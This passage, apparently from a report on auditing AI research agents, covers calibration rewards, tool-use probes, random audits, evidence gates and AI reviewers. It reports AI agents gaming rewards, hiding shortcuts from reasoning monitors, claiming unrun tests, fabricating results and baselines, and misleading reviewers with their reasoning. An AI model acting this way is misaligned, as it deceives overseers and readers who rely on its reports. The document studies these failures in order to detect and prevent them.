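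*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding a Brier score to a reward for correctness is safe only if the Brier score has no more weight than correctness. If it counts twice as much, an honest claim with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.12 on average, so a deliberate mistake is again the better choice. Adding a logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, is unsafe at any weight because its penalties have no limit. In the paper's experiments on practical datasets, models trained under unsafe rewards sometimes learned to answer wrongly on purpose.

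The Brier score also penalizes overconfidence and underconfidence equally. If the true probability is 95%, stating 99% or 91% lowers the expected score by the same amount. For an agent that decides when to skip tests, overconfidence usually does more harm. Tan and colleagues describe safe rewards that penalize it more. One gives *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, where *q* is the stated probability of being right. Stating 99% then lowers the agent's expected reward nearly four times as much as stating 91%.

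### Charging for errors and for tests

A developer can train an agent to decide which tests to run by penalizing each error according to its consequences and each test according to the resources it uses. This rewards the decision directly, whereas accurate confidence alone doesn't make an agent run the right tests.

Tan and colleagues discuss a quiz in which a right answer scores 1 point, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −*t*/(1 − *t*). Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. With *t* = 0.95, a wrong answer loses 19 points.

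This becomes the earlier rule for accepting a claim untested if "running the test" replaces "declining to answer". When a test carries a penalty of 1 and an error a penalty of 20, an agent that skips the test gains 1 if the claim is right and loses a net 19 if it is wrong, since it still avoids the test's penalty.

The same idea fixes the problem with a flat penalty on tool calls. When the reward reflects real losses and the resources each check uses, counting the shared examples raises it by 19.99, repeating the training run lowers it by 0.7, and reopening the settings file lowers it by 0.01. The agent then has a reason to run the vital check and skip the other two.

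Tan and colleagues prove that every safe confidence reward is equivalent to a weighted average of such quizzes over all values of *t*, plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers. Their formula implies that the combined Brier reward gives a threshold of 50% ten times as much weight as one of 95%, so a model has little incentive to be accurate in the range where an agent decides to skip tests. The logarithmic reward above weights all thresholds equally.

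To base penalties on the consequences of skipped checks, the grader has to find out which untested claims were wrong. If the agent's own report is the only source of that information, a larger penalty gives the agent more reason to hide its errors.

### Knowledge that models don't act on

An agent may already have the information it needs, which is worth checking before retraining it. Sun and colleagues tested for this using When2Tool's 18 environments. Some tasks involve calculations that may be too large to do unaided, others need facts the model may not know, and the rest have procedures that may be too long to follow reliably. Easy versions include naming the capital of France, and hard ones include looking up invented places.

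Models called tools far too often. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped some but made others much worse. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call.

Sun and colleagues then recorded each model's internal activations just before it began to answer. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on 900 examples to predict from these activations whether the model would fail without a tool. On 2,250 new tasks, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96 for the six models, so the activations contained much better information about the need for a tool than the models' behaviour suggested.

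The probe's output determined the opening sentence of the model's answer, which said either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. The instruction to use tools sparingly reduced calls by about as much but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points. Training the models on examples of good tool use did not consistently reduce their tool calls.

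The probe may partly be recognising kinds of task. An invented place name or a trillion-scale multiplication is easy to spot, but an experiment that will surprise everyone has no such obvious sign. The probe still had an AUROC of at least 0.83 within each difficulty level, so it wasn't relying only on how hard the tasks looked. The tools in When2Tool also supply answers the model lacks, whereas a verification step tests an answer it already has. A probe for research agents would need training on past predictions and their results, and it would still estimate only how likely an error is, not how much damage it would do.

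### A run shows only one outcome

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the value of each call instead. They studied agents that answer questions about images using tools that read text, find objects or estimate depth. Just before and after each of 15,782 tool calls, they made the agent choose an answer. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one in 11.8% of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 9.9%. In the other 78.3%, the agent's choice stayed the same.

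ToolGate is a small classifier that reads the agent's work so far and the tool call the agent proposes. If the call seems unlikely to help, ToolGate blocks it and the agent continues without the result. In tests with two models, this cut token use to 64–69% of the original and kept average accuracy about the same. With training examples from the same kinds of question, the smaller model also became 1.65 points more accurate.

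Ideally, Liu and colleagues would have trained ToolGate on the value of information, which here is how much a call changes the chance of a right final answer. But each run shows the outcome either with the call or without it, never both. They therefore counted a call as worth making only if it immediately turned a wrong answer into a right one and the agent's final answer was also right. As they acknowledge, this substitute misses calls that help only later.

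The substitute would train a research agent poorly. It would count a control experiment as useless if the experiment showed that a claim was wrong without revealing what was right. It would also count most tests of good claims as useless because they change nothing, though running them can be worthwhile because a few do change the conclusion. When catching an error would save 20 times the resources that a perfect test uses, even a 6% chance of finding one justifies the test, but a gate designed to save tokens could easily block it.

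Developers can sometimes estimate what would have happened if the agent had made the opposite choice about a verification step. When an agent runs a reliable test of a claim, the result shows whether the claim was right, and therefore roughly what would have happened if the agent had relied on it without testing. Developers therefore need training runs in which the agent performs tests it would normally skip. For experiments on a computer, they can also copy the agent's state and continue once with the test and once without it. They would have to repeat this many times because the two continuations can also differ by chance, and that much repetition is rarely practical in a laboratory.

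### Penalising the mention of a shortcut

A developer who wants fewer skipped tests might penalise the model whenever it writes about skipping one. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar case, a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

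If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The comparison doesn't show whether it also caused the increase in shortcuts.

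The run involved private reasoning, but the same incentive applies to a research agent's report. Suppose a grader deducts 0.3 for each claim the agent labels as untested, and running the test lowers the agent's score by 0.1. The agent scores higher by testing than by honestly labeling the claim as untested, but it scores highest by skipping the test without saying so, which loses no points. Reviewers who mark down papers for admitting gaps create the same pressure.

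An agent should therefore never receive less reward for disclosing a skipped check than for not mentioning it. Developers who want fewer skipped checks can audit which checks ran and penalize a skipped one by the same amount whether or not the agent disclosed it.

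## How skipped and claimed checks can be audited

An auditor can run any test that an agent discloses it skipped. If the agent reports that it ran the test, the auditor can look for the run in the records, which usually takes far less time than repeating the test.

### Testing a random sample of skipped steps

An auditor can estimate how often an agent's confident predictions are wrong by running some of the tests the agent skipped. In the earlier example, an agent skipped testing 600 predictions it made with 97% confidence, but only 80% were right. An auditor who tests 30 of them will find about six errors, when 97% accuracy would produce about one. The audit costs 30, compared with 600 for testing every prediction and 2,400 in losses from the 120 errors.

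The 30 claims tested have to be a random sample. If the agent picks them, it can choose its safest predictions. If the auditor picks the most doubtful claims, each test will catch more errors, but the result won't show how many errors the other claims contain. Auditors can test both a random sample and the most doubtful claims if they count the results separately.

The agent also shouldn't know in advance which claims the auditor will test, because it could then be careful with only those. In the previous section's web-dashboard experiment, a model stopped changing the charts' colours when it learned that the automatic test was working again. It is safer for the agent to submit all its claims, marking the untested ones, before the auditor draws a sample using random numbers the agent can't predict.

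Random audits can also remove the incentive to report tests that never ran. Under the grader that read only the final report, an agent earned 0.8 points on average by running a test and reporting the result, and 1 point by skipping it and reporting a pass. Suppose an auditor checks 5% of reported tests and deducts points for any that never ran. A deduction of more than 4 points makes false reports earn less on average than honest tests, because 5% of 4 is 0.2, the gap between the two scores. If the auditor checks only 1%, the deduction has to exceed 20 points. The deduction should apply even if the untested claim turns out to be right, but never to a skip that the agent disclosed.

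### How many audits are enough

If a share *e* of the claims whose checks were skipped is wrong, the chance that *n* random audits find no error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For small *e*, this falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*e*, so after *n* clean audits the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, an auditor needs about 300 audits if none finds an error, and more if some do.

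| Errors found | Audits needed to support a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 300 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 95 | 475 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 125 | 630 | 3,100 |

The 5% and 0.2% columns match the earlier cut-offs for errors that lose 20 and 500 times what a test costs. The auditor should set the number of audits beforehand, because stopping whenever the record looks good makes the bound too optimistic.

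Even a good agent can easily have an error in its audit record. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 audits without an error, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance.

Sampling saves less work when the agent has skipped few tests. If it skipped 400, the auditor would have to run 211 of them and find no errors to be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of the claims are wrong. If only a few dozen claims have very high stakes, testing them all makes more sense.

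The audit also needs a reliable test. The imperfect test from earlier catches 80% of wrong claims and wrongly fails 10% of right ones. If 1% of claims are wrong, 10.7% of all claims will fail the test, and nearly all of those failures will be false alarms. An auditor who knows the test's error rates can correct for this, but after 300 audits the true rate of wrong claims could plausibly be anywhere from 0% to 6%. Repeating the test on the claims that failed removes many of the false alarms but doesn't find the wrong claims that passed.

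A clean record covers only the agent and the kinds of claims that the auditor sampled, so the record has to start again when the model changes or the agent moves to a new field.

### Sampling high-stakes claims more often

Suppose an agent skips tests on 1,000 claims. An error would cause a loss of 20 units for 900 of them and 500 units for the other 100. An auditor who can run 95 tests and picks claims at random will test only nine or ten of the high-stakes claims on average. If 6% of the high-stakes claims are wrong, the auditor is more likely than not to miss all of those errors.

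The auditor could instead test 45 of the ordinary claims, or one in 20, and 50 of the high-stakes claims, or one in two. Suppose the auditor finds two errors in the first group and three in the second. Each ordinary error then stands for 20, and each high-stakes error stands for two, so the estimate is 40 + 6 = 46 wrong claims out of 1,000, or 4.6%. Dividing the five errors by the 95 audits would give 5.3%, which is too high because high-stakes claims make up a larger share of the sample than of the full set.

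The estimated loss is 800 from the ordinary claims and 3,000 from the high-stakes ones. Finding the three high-stakes errors also lets the agent correct them, which avoids a loss of up to 1,500 with 50 units of testing.

### Correcting an average with a measured sample

When a researcher needs only an average, such as the average yield of a group of chemical reactions, a small random sample of measurements can correct an estimate based on a large number of predictions. Medical researchers often need to do this because, as *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* notes, they may have scans or validated clinical results for only a fraction of a study's participants.

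Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that works with any prediction system. For an average, the estimate is

mean of the predictions − mean of (prediction − measured value) in the sample.

Suppose an agent predicts the yields of 1,000 reactions as fractions between 0 and 1, and the predictions average 0.62. A laboratory measures 50 of the reactions, chosen at random, and finds that their predicted yields were too high by 0.08 on average. The corrected estimate of the mean yield for all 1,000 reactions is 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54.

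The 95% confidence interval extends on either side by

1.96 × √(variance of the errors/*n* + variance of the predictions/*N*),

where *n* is the number of measured cases and *N* the number of predictions. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the predictions one of 0.20, the interval is 0.54 ± 0.03. The fifty measurements alone would give about ± 0.06, if the yields have a standard deviation of 0.22. Getting down to ± 0.03 without the predictions would take about 200 measurements.

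Poor predictions can make the estimate worse. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.30, the interval would be ± 0.08, wider than with the measurements alone. In simulations, *Cross-prediction-powered inference* found that using only the measured cases worked best when the predictors provided no information about the outcome.

The same formula can estimate how many of an agent's untested claims are right, using the agent's stated confidence in each claim as the prediction. The confidence scores narrow the interval only if they separate right claims from wrong ones. If the agent states 97% for every claim, the scores add nothing to the audit results.

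The basic method assumes that the measured and unmeasured cases come from the same distribution, so the sample should be random. It also assumes that the prediction system has not learned from the measured cases. If the agent adjusts its predictions to fit the fifty results, the measured error will be too small.

The correction applies to the average and doesn't show that any single claim is right. An average error of 0.08 could mean that every prediction is 0.08 too high, or that nine in ten are exact and the tenth is 0.8 too high. Even with a standard deviation of 0.10, a yield that the agent predicted as 0.70 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.82. A paper could report the mean yield of the 1,000 reactions with some confidence, but a chemist who wants to use one of them should still run it.

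### Linking each claim to a run

Whether an outsider can audit a test that an agent says it ran depends on what records the agent's software kept. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems and found that the code had been released for 83% of them, but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run had been released for only 38%. An outsider who has only the code can't tell which of the possible tests the agent ran.

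A full log can still leave the auditor with a lot of work. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that logs of an agent's actions are not enough because they don't show which evidence supports which claim. They propose measuring how many claims are linked to evidence, whether that evidence supports them, whether conflicting evidence is visible, and how much effort an audit takes.

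Suppose an AI scientist claims that a training penalty improves accuracy by two points. A useful record would list every run with and without the penalty, the versions of the code and data, the result files, and the script that calculated the difference. An auditor could then recalculate the difference in minutes. If the agent skipped a test, the record would include its prediction, its confidence, and a note that the test was not run.

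Links also help expose claims that no longer match the work. Rasheed and colleagues cite an outside evaluation of The AI Scientist in which the agent planned to test several settings of a cross-validation procedure. After later changes, its code tested only one, but the paper still described the broader test. A reader who followed a link from that sentence to its runs would have found only one setting.

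In another case from the same evaluation, the agent tried to reduce the computation used in training without losing accuracy. Accuracy improved but computation increased, and the paper still reported better training efficiency. A link from that claim to the run behind it would have led to a real run with a real accuracy figure, so an auditor also has to check whether the run measured what the paper claims.

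### Gates that reject unsupported claims

Software can block a claim until it finds the matching record. Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested this with two gates. Before a run, the approval gate checks that the agent has specified which run, files and measurements will count as proof of success, and rejects placeholders such as "TBD". After the run, the verification gate queries MLflow, a program that gives each run an identifier and stores its results. It passes the claim only if the run exists and has finished, the promised files are there, and any required measurements are within the stated range.

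Chen gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight short machine-learning tasks under three set-ups. In the first, Chen prompted the agent to reflect on and criticise its work, but nothing enforced these instructions.

| Set-up | Successes verified | What happened to the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 0 of 8 | The agent claimed all 8 as successes |
| Verification gate only | 5 or 6 of 8 (the paper's tables differ) | The gate rejected 2 |
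| Both gates | 7 of 8 | The approval gate blocked 1 |

In the first result, "not verified" means that no matching record existed. Logging to MLflow was optional in that set-up, so the agent may have done some of the work without logging it, but readers had no way to tell which.

Chen reports that false claims fell from 100% with prompts alone to 25% with the verification gate and 0% with both gates. But the 25% consists of the two claims that the verification gate caught, so neither would have reached a reader. The 0% is nearly true by definition, because it counts claims that passed the gate without the evidence it checks for. The experiment shows that the agent could produce the evidence when the software required it, with little added time. All eight tasks took 26 minutes with both gates and 24 with neither. One run of eight tasks with one model can't show how often agents would produce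 the evidence elsewhere.

The approval gate mainly helped by catching problems before a run instead of after it. In one task, the agent promised eight measurements, but its code would have logged only five. The gate rejected the plan, and the agent resubmitted it with five. This prevented a wasted run, but it also let the agent pass by promising less. If one of the three dropped measurements had been an important control, the gate would have approved its removal. An auditor should therefore keep the original plan and see every change to it.

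The task that the approval gate blocked is listed as verified in the set-up without the gate, so the gate may have stopped work that would have succeeded.

Neither gate would catch a misattributed number, because the run, the file and the number all exist. Misattributed numbers were the most common kind of unsupported number that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. An agent that can write to the record could also log a number it never calculated, so the software that runs the experiment should write the record, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

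### People with access to the code and logs

FARS, the automated system mentioned at the start, already has many of these safeguards. It turns each proposal into a list of experiments, runs them one at a time and saves the results (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *FARS*). Before the writing begins, an agent makes a blueprint that links each central claim to its experiments and files. Another step compares the numbers in the draft with those files. In its first public deployment, the system produced 166 papers at about $1,120 each.

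Fifty-five volunteers, all with experience of peer review, then wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers. They had the code, logs and raw output, and their instructions required them to check each paper's claims against these. They flagged an integrity problem in 47 reviews, covering 39 papers, or 28%. A language model also sorted the written comments by type of problem:

| Problem | Reviews that described it | Of these, reviews that flagged a violation |
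|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design, such as unfair comparisons or hidden bad runs | 64 | 22 |
| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Invented methods or baselines | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated results | 21 | 16 |
| Invented citations | 16 | 13 |

An agent's own links between claims and files did not prevent serious problems, including invented baselines that an outsider with the code could identify. Most of the papers that failed were also weak in other ways. Reviewers flagged 43.5% of the papers they gave the lowest score and 2% of those they gave the highest score awarded.

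The numbers don't support Tang and colleagues' claim that reviewers reliably caught the gravest failures. The 47 flags were spread over 39 papers, so at most eight papers received a flag from more than one reviewer, although two-thirds of the papers had two or three reviews. If every review had the same 16.7% chance of containing a flag, regardless of the paper, reviewers would have flagged about 42 papers, close to the actual 39. Either many reviewers missed problems that others found, or they disagreed about what counts as a violation. Papers with only one review may therefore have more problems than were flagged.

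### Automated reviewers

Volunteers can't read every paper that agents produce, so researchers are also testing AI reviewers. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) built a benchmark, CRED, around a list of error types in economic policy research. Their own project had generated 1,000 such papers, more than they could have experts review.

About eighteen months earlier, the best models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best found five in six, and in July the model Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest price of finding half the errors also fell about 90-fold in a year.

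The 99% is the model's recall, the share of errors it found. Precision, the share of objections that are correct, also matters, because a reviewer that objected to every sentence would have perfect recall. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision only for an older model, Codex 5.5, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the newer model reached 99% by raising more false alarms.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain an error, and a reviewer flags 99 of them along with 30% of the sound papers. It flags 369 papers in total, and 27% of those contain an error. One of the 631 papers it passes contains an error. An auditor could rely on this reviewer to clear papers but would have to investigate the papers it flags.

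The benchmark also relies on planted errors, and the test that produced the 99% used only one per paper. Recall fell when papers contained several errors, as papers by agents often do. An agent's own mistakes may be of kinds that aren't on the list. The AI reviewers' confidence scores were also too poorly calibrated to show when a person could safely skip reading the paper, a weakness they share with the agents they check.

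### Reading the paper or running the code

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarises the results of the largest test of agents checking each other. Over twelve weeks, a community of 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly on small language models. The agents also kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to output files.

One laboratory's agents founded a journal, where AI referees at first read only the text of each paper. The referees caught a known flaw in 11 of 16 drafts. They also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts had hidden flaws, an objection from these referees would raise the chance that a draft had one from 50% to only 52%. Such referees would also object to a disclosed skip almost as often as to a hidden one, which gives agents a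 reason not to disclose.

Access to the code made a large difference. During an interruption in refereeing, the journal's AI editor read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found that each paper's claims differed seriously from what its code did. One program looked up the answer key, and another overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. Prompted by the editor's warning, a different agent checked its own paper, found that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment, and withdrew the paper. Accuracy was 91.7% with the leak and 64.6% without it, too low to be statistically significant.

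A guest editor also turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees had some sense of which problems mattered, but only running the programs could show which criticisms overturned the conclusion.

Agents that recalculated headline findings from saved output files reproduced every claim they tested. This shows that the numbers matched the files, but not that the experiments were sound or that the authors understood the results. Checking numbers against files would also miss errors of interpretation. At one point, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by a service's usage limits and described them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as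 proof that no effect existed.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

About two-thirds of those 936 agents ran on Claude models, and Maier notes that agents from the same model families shared blind spots. Torres (2026) similarly reports in *No. 036* that a protein-design team's separate reviewer agent helped but still missed errors because it shared assumptions with the agents it was reviewing.

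Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors will get past both. If the second misses 80% of the errors that the first misses, 8% will get past both, so adding the second checker only reduces missed errors from 10% to 8%. An auditor can measure this overlap by planting 200 known errors, of which the first checker will miss about 20. If the second misses about two of those 20, its misses are independent of the first's. If it misses 16, the two checkers miss mostly the same errors.

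Using a checker from a different model family should reduce the overlap. Lu and colleagues found that models gained most from a checker of another family. Torres describes MoltJournal, an online journal for AI agents that draws its review panels from different families where possible. But models from different families can still miss the same errors, because they are trained on much of the same published material.

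Checkers can also inherit mistakes from what they read. Rasheed and colleagues point out that a reviewer agent often sees the same plan and evidence as the writer, so it confirms that the paper is consistent but misses earlier errors. The agent's explanation can also mislead a reviewer. *Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) reports that after cybersecurity incidents involving Claude models, an automated reviewer flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it saw the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results.

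A checker should therefore judge a claim from the code, the raw output and the original plan before reading the agent's justification. The justification can still help, since some apparent problems have good explanations.

Some audits should also bypass the AI reviewers by running the real experiment for a random sample of the claims that every reviewer passed. Any failures will reveal errors that all of the reviewers missed. As before, it takes about 300 such experiments without a failure to support an error rate below 1% among the claims that passed.

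## Fixed requirements or the agent's own judgement

Audits can show how often an agent's untested claims are wrong, but someone still has to decide what the agent may leave untested. The argument for letting the agent decide has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human scientists skip checks constantly.
2. Skipping a check is right when the check costs more than the loss it can be expected to prevent.
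3. In some fields, some agents can estimate this as well as people can.
4. Those agents should therefore be allowed to skip checks in those fields.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true. A chemist doesn't analyse the contents of every labelled bottle, and few biologists repeat the published experiments they build on. But scientists may be able to skip these checks only because other people catch some of their mistakes. Bisht and colleagues make this point in reply to the objection that human scientists are also biased and often wrong. They compare an AI system with science as a whole, where peer review, replication and the risk to reputations help correct individual errors. A defender of the argument can answer that agents' papers can go through the same process, but that answer works only if the reviewers don't make the same mistakes as the agent.

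The second premise is the decision rule from earlier, which leads to bad decisions when the calculation leaves something out. An operator may ignore losses that fall on readers, and nobody can estimate the value of a surprise they haven't imagined. Bisht and colleagues recall that in 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which an established theorem ruled out for periodic crystals. Other scientists were hostile for years, and he received a Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. Before 1982, anyone estimating the value of checking whether a crystal obeyed the theorem would have put it near zero. This is a good reason to test some confident claims at random, but not to test all of them.

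Evidence for the third premise is mixed. When models and experts predicted laboratory results, only the experts could tell which outcomes were predictable. Narrower systems have done better. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds more successfully than experienced chemists.

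An agent also has to take account of the results of the tests it runs. Bisht and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. Agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs, and refuting evidence led them to revise a belief in only 26% of cases. For an agent like this, the decision rule would recommend skipping almost every test, because a result that can't change the agent's conclusion has no value. But an agent that ignores evidence deserves less trust, so it shouldn't be excused from testing. Newer models may do better, and the premise needs to hold for only some agents in some fields, but someone has to measure which ones.

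The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises alone, even if they all hold. An agent may estimate the value of a test well but hide that it skipped the test, or consider only its operator's losses. The argument is much stronger if it covers only skips that the agent discloses and someone else audits.

AI developers already ask their models for this kind of honesty. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, such as working carefully even if nobody will check and being honest about what they did and didn't do. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to mislead people and to express uncertainty. Presenting an untested claim as tested violates both documents, but skipping a test and disclosing it doesn't, and neither document lists experiments that a research agent must run. Models also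 may not do what their developers ask. Among the 135 agent-written papers discussed earlier, some from each company's models claimed work the agent had not done.

### How agents differ from human scientists

Thousands of projects can use the same model, so they can all make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 projects each rely on an untested assumption that has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about 20 projects will be wrong, and their disagreement with the others may expose them. If all the projects rely on one model's belief about the same fact, there is a 98% chance that none is wrong and a 2% chance that all are, in which case their agreement would look like strong confirmation.

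Each project, considered alone, should skip a test that uses 1 unit of resources, because the test would prevent an average loss of only 0.4 units. But when the projects share the assumption being tested, one test could serve all of them and prevent an average loss of 400 units across them. An agent working on one project can't see this, so someone who oversees many projects needs to decide whether to test shared assumptions.

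Using models from different companies may help less than one would hope. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies the full text of 102 papers and asked for new hypotheses extending the work. For papers on materials, they estimated that ten hypotheses from one model contained 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from different models contained 3.6. For biology papers, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1. Hypotheses that extend the same paper will naturally overlap, and models with similar ideas don't necessarily make the same errors. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement between models as independent confirmation.

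A scientist who skips a check and publishes a false result may lose a grant or a job, but an agent has no career at stake. Penalties therefore have to fall on the people and companies that run the agent, for example by taking away its permission to skip tests. The agent also doesn't need publications to keep a job, which removes one human motive for exaggeration, although training that rewards apparent success can also lead it to exaggerate.

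The third difference favours agents. If an agent's operator has saved its state and can still run the same model, an auditor can return the agent to the moment before a decision and watch it decide a hundred times, which is impossible with a human scientist. The auditor can then estimate how often the agent would skip a check, even if the real project contains only one such decision. But re-running the agent doesn't restore any laboratory samples it has used up.

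Records also take work to read. In *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, a review of machine learning in fundamental physics, Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) warn that verifying an agent's analysis can become as hard as writing the analysis by hand.

### Always verify

A rule that agents must test every claim doesn't depend on the agents knowing when they are right. It works well where tests are quick and decisive. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, most recent AI discoveries have been in areas where verification is relatively fast, such as mathematics. Grosso and colleagues explain that a proof checker lets agents explore aggressively because it exposes their failures. They write that physics has no equivalent, because the correctness of an analysis is probabilistic and often becomes clear only in hindsight.

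Software can enforce some quick checks in any field. Claude Science, Anthropic's workbench for researchers, includes a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations before returning results, according to R&D World. These checks don't test whether a claim about cells or materials is true.

A rule that an agent may report only tested claims is too strict when experiments are slow. If an agent has 100 claims and its laboratory has time for only 40 tests, the agent must drop the other 60, even any that are almost certainly right. Reporting those claims as untested would at least let readers decide for themselves.

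Requiring a test also doesn't guarantee a good one. The agent that reported 41 of 41 runs complete did run a check, but the check could not detect the missing runs. And testing can't cover everything. Grosso and colleagues point out that physicists can't fully validate a method on situations they haven't yet observed, which is where new discoveries lie.

### Requirements by claim and stakes

People can instead decide in advance which tests each kind of claim needs. Grosso and colleagues do this for physics, basing the requirement on how an analysis uses a model's output.

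| Use of the output | Likely effect of a poor model | What physicists should do |
|---|---|---|
| Condensing raw detector signals | The experiment needs more data | Measure the model's efficiency and allow for it |
| Exploring data for ideas | Physicists follow false leads or miss real ones | Test the ideas on data not used to find them |
| Simulating events quickly | Bias can reach the final result | Correct the simulation using independent data and include the remaining uncertainty |
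| Testing a hypothesis or claiming a discovery | A false discovery | Quantify the uncertainties and validate the result independently |

For example, an algorithm that picks out particular sprays of particles might find 60% of them instead of 80%. If it lets through the same amount of background, physicists need about 1.8 times as much data to reach the same statistical significance. The result is still valid as long as they know the algorithm finds only 60%.

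Exploration needs a separate test because a search through enough data will find something unusual by chance. If an agent examines 100 independent regions, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, it has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Grosso and colleagues therefore want agents to develop and tune their analyses only on simulated data, and to keep the real observations for the final test. An agent that tunes its analysis on the real data can mistake chance fluctuations for a discovery.

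This arrangement can fail when a result moves from one category to another. An agent may call a claim exploratory, skip the test, and then present it as a finding in the abstract. A use that looks harmless can also become harmful. If the particle algorithm's efficiency depends on how many collisions happen at once, and this dependence differs between the simulation and the real detector, a fixed correction will bias the result.

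Two claims in the same category can differ greatly in how likely they are to be right, so a fixed rule will require some wasteful tests and dangerously let agents skip others. The rule may also stay in force long after agents have improved.

Bisht and colleagues propose requiring AI agents to register every hypothesis they generate in a public, machine-readable repository before running any simulation or automated laboratory test. An agent can do this automatically, so the requirement adds little work. The repository would show how many hypotheses an agent had tried before it reported a success, and readers could ask what happened to the rest. It would also preserve failures that journals rarely publish, which developers could use to train better agents.

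Registration doesn't show that an agent ran a test properly. An operator could also run experiments privately and register only the hypotheses that worked. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to get researchers to agree and comply, but argue that if registration were automatic, anyone evading it would be doing so deliberately.

Bisht and colleagues also recommend using scientific simulators as verifiers during training. A program that simulates the motion of molecules, for example, can score far more of a model's predictions than a laboratory can. Using simulators this way doesn't make them a substitute for experiment. In the paper's example, a simulation may predict that ions move easily through a new battery material, while boundaries between crystal grains block them in a real sample. Until such problems are solved, they want AI to work as a "co-scientist", with people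 responsible for at least one major part of the research.

### Permission that an agent earns

Under the third arrangement, an agent begins by testing everything. Once audits have shown a low error rate for one kind of claim, its operator lets it skip tests for that kind, and withdraws the permission if the rate rises. Physicists already treat some software this way. Grosso and colleagues write that once physicists have rigorously validated an algorithm for classifying particles, they need to know its overall error rates and the conditions in which those rates hold, but they don't need to understand each of its decisions.

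The operator has to decide how many errors to allow before withdrawing an agent's permission to skip tests. If a single error were enough, even very accurate agents would eventually lose permission. Suppose the operator audits one in ten skipped tests and withdraws permission if a batch of 100 audits finds more than three errors. An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 2% chance of losing permission in each batch. If its error rate rises to 5%, the chance is 74%.

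By the end of that batch, however, the agent has skipped 1,000 tests, and about 50 of the claims are wrong. By the time the operator learns of the problem, readers may have relied on the wrong claims. Finding out this late is tolerable when choosing which program to run next, but not when choosing a drug dose.

An agent also can't earn permission for rare kinds of claims, because supporting a very low error rate takes hundreds of clean audits. If the model changes, the agent has to earn permission again. People may also be tempted to extend the permission to work that the agent's record doesn't cover. Grosso and colleagues advise caution whenever physicists use a tool on data very different from the data it was trained and checked on.

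Operators can combine the last two arrangements by requiring tests for all claims with severe or irreversible consequences and letting agents earn permission to skip tests for the rest. The fixed requirement limits the harm an agent can do before an audit exposes a problem.

### A repeating pattern in virus DNA

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered a novel enzyme system", with only high-level direction from the company's scientists (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). Anthropic presented this as an early result from its new biology laboratory. The system occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of a gene for a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned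 into a gene-editing tool.

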